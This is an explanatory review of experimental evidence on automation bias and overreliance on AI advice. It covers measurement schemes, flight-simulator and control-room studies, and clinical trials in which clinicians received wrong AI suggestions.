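# How robust is the experimental evidence for automation bias and overreliance on AI?

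## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, without using available evidence that the system is wrong. The idea developed in the 1990s, when psychologists observed how pilots in flight simulators dealt with faulty automation. Researchers have since studied it in medicine, military systems and, most recently, everyday work with chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

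Automation bias matters for AI because in many of its uses, the system recommends and a person decides. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people often prefer this arrangement as a way of keeping a human in control. The person has real control only if they catch a fair share of the system's errors.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is doing the wrong thing because a machine advised it, as when a driver follows her navigation app into a side street despite a "road closed" sign at the corner. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when she speeds through a village because the app's usual chime for a lower limit did not sound, although she has just passed the sign. Both count as automation bias because the signs were in plain view. If a flood had washed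 out the side street an hour earlier and there had been no sign, the same turn would be bad luck. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) make the same distinction in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* for a pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction. The pilot's error may be automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with the instruction, but not if there is no contrary evidence.

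Complacency, a related term from the same research, means that people are worse at detecting a system's malfunctions when automation runs a task than when they run it by hand. Overreliance is a broader term for accepting machine advice when rejecting it would have been the better choice, given the evidence the person had or could easily get. Underreliance is rejecting advice when accepting it would have been better, as when a driver ignores an accurate warning of a traffic jam. Trust is an attitude rather than an action, and someone can distrust a system but still have to use it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on advice at the right moments.

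Whether an error counts as automation bias depends heavily on what "available" evidence means. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if the person could recognise it as contradictory with proper effort and the expertise their role requires. Evidence that is in the system but too hard to reach, because of bad design or an unreasonable workload, does not count. By this definition, an experiment that hides the contrary evidence, or allows only four seconds to find it, does not measure automation bias.

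### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person never looks at the evidence, and strong automation bias when the person looks at it but sides with the machine anyway. A driver who keeps her eyes on her navigation app and misses a "road closed" sign shows the weak form. She shows the strong form if she reads and understands the sign but takes the road because she thinks the app has better information. A reminder to check might help in the weak case, but it would do little for someone who has already checked.

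For the weak form, they cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which medical students prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. The students erred partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. For the strong form, they cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of a conflicting AI figure 67 times. Twenty-nine of those switches improved the estimate. The other 38 replaced a sound assessment with a wrong one, which gives an automation bias rate of 7%.

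Those 38 switches may not have been biased. An expert who feels unsure, and who has seen the software do well, has a reason to defer to it, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this objection and reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of the user's self-confidence. They also offer a counterexample, in which a loan officer's low confidence does not excuse his deference. He leans towards approving an applicant with irregular income but is unsure, so he defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant high-risk, although he knows that its data contain too few such applicants.

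The loan officer shows that strong automation bias is possible, but not that the pathologists had it. Their switches helped 29 times and did harm 38 times, which is close to even, and the tally alone doesn't show what results an expert looking at the slide should have expected. Automation bias depends on what the person had reason to expect before learning the outcome, but most of the usual measures record only outcomes.

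### Eight possible outcomes

In most recent experiments on reliance, participants answer alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. In a task with two possible answers, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight outcomes. Researchers classify these outcomes using three competing schemes. The traditional scheme uses only the advice and the final answer. The "appropriateness" scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. The "dominance" scheme, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed the same year, covers all eight outcomes and sorts them by whether the decision ended well or badly.

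| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Appropriateness label | Dominance label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | none | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | none | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
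| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | none | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | none | Beneficial reliance |

The dominance and traditional schemes define overreliance differently. Under the dominance scheme, a person who starts with a wrong answer and switches to the right one on good advice shows "beneficial overreliance", although most people would consider that sensible. Under the traditional scheme, a person who starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice and keeps it has overrelied, although the advice may have changed nothing. A rate of "overreliance" in an abstract is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases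 it includes.

Only the four rows in which the first answer and the advice differ show whether the advice changed anyone's answer. When the two match, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, the final answer gives no basis for inferring reliance. Matching advice may make a person more confident, but the table doesn't record confidence. In the row closest to automation bias (right, wrong, wrong), a person answers correctly, receives wrong advice, and switches to the wrong answer. Omission errors fit if one treats the absence of an alert as advice that nothing is wrong. With more than two possible answers, a wrong first answer and wrong advice can differ, so eight rows are no longer enough.

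### From outcomes to measures

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on 90 of them and the person, working alone, is right on 70. Their errors are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to be wrong on a case whether the AI is right or wrong. Then both are right on 63 cases (0.9 × 0.7 × 100) and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, where the AI is right on 27 and the person on 7.

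Now the person sees the advice. She keeps her answer wherever it matches, and in the 34 disagreements she switches to the AI's answer 22 times, 18 times rightly and 4 times wrongly. The common measures come out like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice, out of all cases | 88 of 100 |
| Follow rate, correct advice | Correct advice adopted, out of all correct advice | 81 of 90 (90%) |
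| Follow rate, incorrect advice | Incorrect advice adopted, out of all incorrect advice | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected, out of those that met correct advice | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept, out of those that met incorrect advice | 3 of 7 (43%) |

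An agreement rate of 88% overstates an AI's influence when 66 of those 88 matches existed before the person saw any advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found this problem in four sets of medical decisions, more than 15,000 in all, by 330 practitioners. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but their index of influence, which measures how much agreement rose after the advice appeared, was 0.27 at its highest. In the MRI readings, underreliance was the larger problem. The odds that clinicians would keep a wrong answer despite correct advice were almost seven times the odds that they would correct it.

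Studies should report follow rates separately for correct and incorrect advice because a combined score can hide differences between the two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared plain AI advice with versions that added separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. Adding both raised "appropriate reliance" (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for plain advice, and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%. Only the change on correct advice was statistically significant. The combined score rose because the AI was right on about three trials in four. If it had been right on half of them, the same changes would have raised the score only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

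When the answer is a number and not a choice, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, receives an estimate of 300 and settles on 240 has a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. When two estimates are independent and equally good, averaging them gives a weight of 0.5, so by that standard people typically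 take too little advice. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and a given weight does not show whether the advice was good or bad.

None of these figures shows how a person arrived at the final answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes outcome measures in general for not distinguishing people who weighed the advice before accepting it from people who accepted it without thought. Records of whether people check the advice can help. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether people open the sources behind a chatbot's answer, and treats heavy reliance with little checking as a possible sign of overreliance even when the usual scores look good. Such records are also the most directly relevant to weak automation bias, which is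 defined as a failure to check.

### When following wrong advice is no mistake

The person in the example gets 84 answers right, 14 more than she got alone and 6 fewer than the AI. What should she have done?

The AI is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%. If nothing about a case helps her tell whether the AI is right when they disagree, her best policy is to always take its answer, which would give her 90 correct answers. She would also accept all ten of the AI's errors, including seven where her own first answer was correct. Her follow rate for incorrect advice would then be 100%, the worst possible score, even though she had followed the best policy available.

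If the AI is instead right half the time, she and the AI are both right on 35 cases, only the AI is right on 15, only she is right on 35, and neither is right on 15. They disagree on 50 cases, and the AI is right in 15 of those, or 30%. If she always followed the AI, her follow rate for incorrect advice would again be 100%, but this time following it would be a mistake, because it would reduce her right answers from 70 to 50.

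Always following the AI produces more correct answers than never following it if and only if the AI is more accurate overall than the person. This is because the number of cases that only the AI gets right, minus the number that only the person gets right, equals the difference between their total scores (27 − 7 = 90 − 70). The rule holds even if their errors are not independent.

Experimenters need cases of wrong advice to study automation bias. An AI that errs once in ten cases supplies few of them, so experimenters may be tempted to add more. If participants reasonably expect an AI to be right 90% of the time and the experimenter has set it to 50% without telling them, a high rate of following its advice shows that they did not detect the change, but not that their original expectation was unreasonable.

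Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways to grade a person's reliance on AI advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. In one of their examples, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI on one of its rare errors, they have overrelied by outcome but acted sensibly by strategy. In another example, two identical loan applications receive identical AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would make the same decision right for one applicant and wrong for the other. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should grade the strategy or drop the phrase "appropriate reliance".

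However, high average accuracy does not always justify following an automated aid. The calculation above assumed that the case itself held no clue about whether the aid was right. A driver whose navigation app is right 99 times in 100 should still stop at a "road closed" sign, because the sign gives information about that street that the app's average accuracy does not. Automation bias is a fault because the person fails to use such evidence even when checking it would take little effort.

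Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who draws the right conclusions from the same information. A person overrelies on the AI if their rate is higher than the ideal. The method also splits the lost accuracy into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

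In the running example, suppose the evidence in each case were good enough to show who was right. An ideal decision-maker would then score 97, missing only the 3 cases on which both the person and the AI are wrong. One who followed the AI in 22 disagreements, as the person did, but only when it was right, would score 92. The person scored 84, which is 13 below the ideal. She lost 5 of those answers by following the AI too rarely and 8 by following it in the wrong disagreements.

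Applying the split to real data can change the explanation for poor results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer law-school admission questions with AI help, and suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues fitted their ideal decision-maker to the same answers it had to predict, which overstates how well it could do, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers. We can learn little from such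 an experiment about when people should overrule an AI.

### Why an unaided baseline is needed

Of the ten cases that the AI gets wrong, the person working alone would get seven right if her errors were independent of the AI's. In that case, if she gets only three right with the AI's advice, the advice has done harm. But real errors are seldom independent, because a blurred scan or a badly worded question can cause both people and software to make mistakes.

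*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a large overlap between human and AI errors. On a suite of AI safety questions, groups of three human raters working without AI advice were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all questions. That works out to only about 37% of the questions the model got wrong, far below the raters' overall score. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means no correlation. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found positively correlated errors in two collections of real forecasts, strongly in one and more modestly in the other.

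If the person's errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.41 in the 90/70 example, the person working alone gets only one or two of the AI's ten errors right instead of seven. An experimenter who then saw assisted people fail on nine of the ten might report massive automation bias, even though the advice had changed hardly anything. Experimenters can avoid this mistake with an unaided baseline, which measures how well comparable people do on the same cases without the AI. Overall unaided accuracy is not a suitable baseline because it includes all the easier cases.

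In a two-step experiment, each participant's first answer serves as the baseline. This design also makes everyone commit to a view before seeing the advice, which people at work may not do. The alternative is a separate group that never sees the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used this design to compare unassisted raters with raters who received various kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments did clearly worse than the unassisted group, with the odds of a correct label down by a little over half. Judgments with confidence ratings lowered the odds by about 30%. Raters who saw only the overall judgment, or help that contained no judgment, also did somewhat worse, but these differences were not statistically significant.

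In that last result, the weakest statistically significant effect had a coefficient of −0.356, and the strongest nonsignificant effect had one of −0.343. That difference is too small to conclude that one kind of help misleads people and the other is harmless.

### What to ask of a study

The near miss concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, which makes it harder to pick the one comparison out of ten that happened to show an effect. Ecological validity is how closely a study's task, people, stakes and machine match those in the setting where someone applies its result.

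The same questions then apply to every study of overreliance, whatever its design:

1. Was evidence against the advice within the participants' reach, and did anyone record whether they looked at it?
2. How well did comparable people do on the same cases without the machine?
3. What were the follow rates for correct and for incorrect advice, taken separately?
4. How accurate was the machine, and what did participants have reason to believe about its accuracy?
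5. How many people took part, how many pieces of wrong advice did each of them meet, and did the researchers preregister the analysis?
6. How far is the experiment from the workplace, clinic or product in which someone wants to use its result?

Collections of studies raise two further questions: how much the true effect varies between studies (heterogeneity), and whether studies that found no effect went unpublished (publication bias).

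## Monitoring experiments in simulated cockpits and control rooms

The best-known early experiment on automation bias compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students work through a simple flight simulation, half with a computerised monitor and half with instruments alone. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives a fuller account.

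The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if they did nothing. The session had 100 such events over about 67 minutes. In the aided group, an aid displayed on-screen messages that reported events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave a wrong directive for six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate.

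| What the aid did | Events | What Skitka counted | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the event correctly | 88 | Correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | Events missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | Directives followed | 3.92 | No directives |
| All events | 100 | Correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

### Missed events

Students using the aid missed 41% of the events that it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Both groups had the same joystick, gauges and ten-second window, so neither a lack of evidence nor a heavy workload can explain the omission errors. An inflated opinion of the aid can't explain them either, because students guessed after the session that it had flagged about 81% of events, when it had actually flagged 94%.

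The effect is very large. Dividing the difference between the groups by the square root of the reported error variance gives (2.44 − 0.18) ÷ √2.28, or about 1.5 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 2.0. The small-sample correction for Hedges' g lowers it only to 1.48. (The degrees of freedom printed beside this result imply 64 students, but the test statistic fits only if there were 79, so the smaller number is probably a misprint.)

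Selective reporting is unlikely to have produced an effect this large. When researchers publish only statistically significant results, false or inflated findings are typically just large enough to be significant. With 40 people in each group, the threshold is a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, and this one is more than three times as large. If the aid had made no difference, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million experiments, and nobody has left that many unpublished. The researchers also designed the experiment around the six silent events, so they are unlikely to have picked that comparison after seeing the data.

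The figure of 1.5 is somewhat inflated, though. Unaided students missed so few events that their scores hardly varied, which lowers the standard deviation used in the calculation. With the aided group's standard deviation alone, the figure would be 1.1 or 1.2.

The effect may not transfer to real work. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit who had two five-minute practice runs and faced no consequences for missing a gauge. Their aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, and the ten-second limit gave them no second chance to notice a reading. The effect is measured in standard deviations, which depend on how much these students differed from one another, so it can't be converted into a miss rate for airline pilots or radiologists.

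How well people monitor automation also depends on what else they have to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform two tasks by hand while an automated system checked for faults. Participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, the problem almost disappeared.

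### The better overall score

Students who had the aid nevertheless responded correctly to about five more events in 100 overall, a statistically significant difference that summaries of the experiment often omit. In the abstract of the 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues write that unaided participants "out-performed" aided ones on a monitoring task, but they do not mention the overall score. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which reported the findings to the industry as a warning about cockpit design, also omits it.

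The scoring probably understates the benefit. The aided group's total sums its results on the three kinds of event (83.03 + 3.56 + 2.08). The unaided group's total adds up only if those students received full marks on the six events for which the aided group got wrong directives, as if unaided students could not have made errors on them.

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. Whether the net gain of five is worthwhile depends on which events matter more. If a mistake on those 12 events did twice as much harm as a mistake on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid.

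One figure in the NASA report appears to be wrong. Skitka writes that aided students were 65% accurate on the six unflagged events, but an average of 2.44 misses means they were 59% accurate. She may have used the commission-error rate by mistake, since 3.92 commission errors out of six is 65%. The published article apparently gives the correct figures, because Aviation Today, drawing on it, reported an omission rate of 41% and a commission rate of 65%.

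### Wrong directives

Commission errors were more common than omission errors. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. But the 65% commission error rate is weaker evidence than the 41% omission error rate, because it has no control group. Skitka left one out because people can't obey an aid they don't have, but they can still press the wrong button without one. Her unaided students failed to respond correctly to 18% of the ordinary events. She did not report how they responded to the six events where the aid gave a wrong directive, so we can't say how much of the 65% is due to the aid.

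The aid also always prompted students to do something, while the correct response to the gauges was generally to do nothing or something else. Someone who prefers acting to waiting would make the same errors, and might make them just as readily if the prompt came from a co-pilot or a buzzer.

Skitka studied this problem in three studies with written scenarios. In the first, 70 students imagined that they were flying a plane, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to choose which engine to shut down. Each student answered 18 versions, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90%, 80% or 50%) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. In the second study, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and in the third, 61 decided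 whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. In these two studies, either the computer indicated a need for action and the gauges did not, or the reverse.

On average, no clear preference for the computer remained. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the means were 0.01 for the plane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. The plane study is precise enough to rule out a large average preference, since its data are compatible with students siding with the computer only about 46% to 55% of the time. For the reactor, the range extends up to about 60%. Individual students differed, though, and the plane study's scores had two peaks, with some students leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

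The students did show a preference for action. When the computer indicated that the reactor should be shut down, they sided with it about 68% of the time, and when the gauges indicated a shutdown, they sided with the gauges about 69% of the time. In the car study, participants showed the same preference only when stopping was safe. Some of the commission errors in the flight simulation may therefore have had little to do with automation.

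Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to look at the gauges, not because they look and then discount them. In the terms of Jovchevski and colleagues, that would be weak automation bias. The scenarios support this conclusion only modestly. The students chose between two percentages, a format that encourages picking the larger one, and they didn't have to look for evidence while doing another task. They evidently had no general belief that computers know better, but that doesn't establish why the people in the simulator made errors.

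### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

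Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some pilots "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none of those indicators had been present. She calls this phantom memory and says it occurred in both the 1998 study and a 2001 study by the same group.

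This is the most striking result in the early literature, because the pilots were professionals and broke a rule they themselves endorsed. It is also hard to interpret. No comparison group received the same false alarm from another source, such as a crew member, so we can't tell whether the pilots trusted the automation or would have acted on any report of fire. The pilots also described their memories after they had shut down the engine, and they may have filled in the missing evidence then to make sense of what they had done.

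Aviation Today mentions a roughly suitable comparison, a study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the problem automatically. The magazine credits "other researchers", but the description resembles a 1992 simulator study of electronic checklists by Mosier, Palmer and Degani. If so, one of the field's founders would have co-written it. Without the number of crews, the two percentages are weak evidence.

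The 1998 study also tested whether making pilots more accountable would reduce their errors, and found no significant effect. Mosier notes that pilots who reported a stronger personal sense of accountability checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That may only be because careful people are more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

### First failures in a simulated control room

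*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) included the control group that the early work on commission errors lacked. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated space capsule and diagnose its faults. One group of 14 then worked without an aid, while the other three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these three groups, the aid also listed the necessary actions, and for another it carried them out once the student agreed.

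The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had told the students to check every diagnosis, and the readings that contradicted this one were a few mouse clicks away. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed it. Of the 14 who worked by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty, according to an exact test. The size of the harm is less certain, because one error among 14 people is compatible with a true unaided error rate of up to about a third. When the aid was right, aided students got close to 100% of the diagnoses right, compared with 91% for the group working by hand.

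The simulator logged which readings each student opened. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the readings they needed and 11 had opened all of them. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

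A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this idea. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower flow. Only one of the 88 students followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, just four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

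Looking without seeing does not fit clearly into either weak or strong automation bias. According to the click log, the person has checked the evidence, but they have not weighed it and decided against it. A researcher who had only the clicks would count these students as strong cases. The evidence is thin, however, because the direct test is based on four people. As with the pilots, the questions came after the decision, so inattention would look the same as a memory that had shifted to match the aid's diagnosis.

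The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the aid by giving half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. When the aid failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues report p < 0.03 for this difference, but an exact test gives 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust in the aid, but for the rest of the session they still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

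Students were no more likely to follow wrong advice after a longer run of good advice. When they met their first wrong diagnosis, 6 of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after twenty. The groups are too small to show that experience made students more careful, but the results do not support the common assumption that complacency builds steadily while a system works. Manzey and colleagues add that a few hours in a laboratory may reveal little about effects that take months or years to develop at work.

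### Results from other research groups

Skitka found similar commission errors in a later study of crews and training, in which 144 students followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong directives, but the same group ran that study on the same simulator. Parasuraman's group, Manzey's group and one led by Nadine Sarter have also produced relevant results. None repeated the original procedure, so their experiments test the general idea and not the original numbers.

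All three studies support automation bias for commission errors, and all three had unaided controls. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail. With an aid, the pilots made better decisions than without one when its information was accurate, and worse decisions when it was inaccurate, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that something was wrong. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in simulated military command decisions. The effect for omission errors is the largest in this literature but has the least direct replication. The closest independent evidence comes from complacency research, which measured whether people noticed an automated system's failures, not whether they noticed events that an aid left unflagged.

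Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a specific action than when it only described the situation, and so did Rovira and colleagues. Manzey and colleagues expected the same result, but 43% of students followed the wrong diagnosis when given the diagnosis alone, 50% when given recommended actions and 36% with automatic repair. This is the closest these experiments come to a failed replication, although with 14 people in each group, Manzey and colleagues could have detected only a very large difference.

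The rates also vary widely within a single laboratory. In two earlier studies by Manzey's group with a similar fault-finding task, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other. In the two 2012 experiments, the rate was 43% in one and, in the other, 20% among students who had not seen the aid fail before.

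## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

As in the flight simulator experiments, medical researchers have given clinicians wrong advice and counted how often they followed it. They report differences in accuracy of about 10 to 60 percentage points. Much of that spread arises because some experiments compare wrong advice with no advice, while others compare it only with correct advice. Figures from the second group add the benefit of correct advice to the harm done by wrong advice.

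### Wrong advice compared with correct advice

The most dramatic figures come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes and experience levels below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

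| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

(The last column fits 11 mammograms per reader and not 12, since the percentages match 24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55. The analysis apparently left one out, which would change little.)

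Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody read a mammogram without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists is due to harm from wrong suggestions. If they would have got half the mammograms right on their own, correct suggestions added 30 points and wrong ones took away 30. If they would have got 75% right, wrong suggestions account for nearly all of the gap, whereas at 25% correct suggestions do. The comparison also assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. The experiment still shows that the suggestions had a strong influence, because a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

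*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of chatbot advice that has the same weakness. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each physician was in.

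In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance and came close to their planned sample of 25 physicians per group.

That score averages all six cases, although only three had flawed recommendations. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points. The loss may have been even larger among physicians who read the recommendations, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

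But both groups had a chatbot. An earlier trial with 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of how such physicians do without one. They scored 42.6% with conventional resources only and 71.4% when they also had a chatbot. By the arithmetic above, the physicians in the 2025 trial scored about 57 to 62% on the cases with flawed recommendations, well over 42.6%. However, the 2025 trial's cases may have been easier, because its physicians with error-free advice scored 13.5 points higher than the chatbot users in the earlier trial. Adding 13.5 points to the 42.6% baseline gives 56%, about level with the scores on flawed cases. This comparison between two trials is crude, but it leaves open whether the flawed advice made anyone worse off than having no chatbot.

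*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, appraises both kinds of experiment. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large the effects are.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include a baseline. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately trained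 to be biased. One such model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Standard predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), to 61.7%. The Hospitalist reports that the unaided cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Neither is likely to explain the drop, because the standard and biased predictions came in the same later block and moved accuracy in opposite directions. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions patients did not have.

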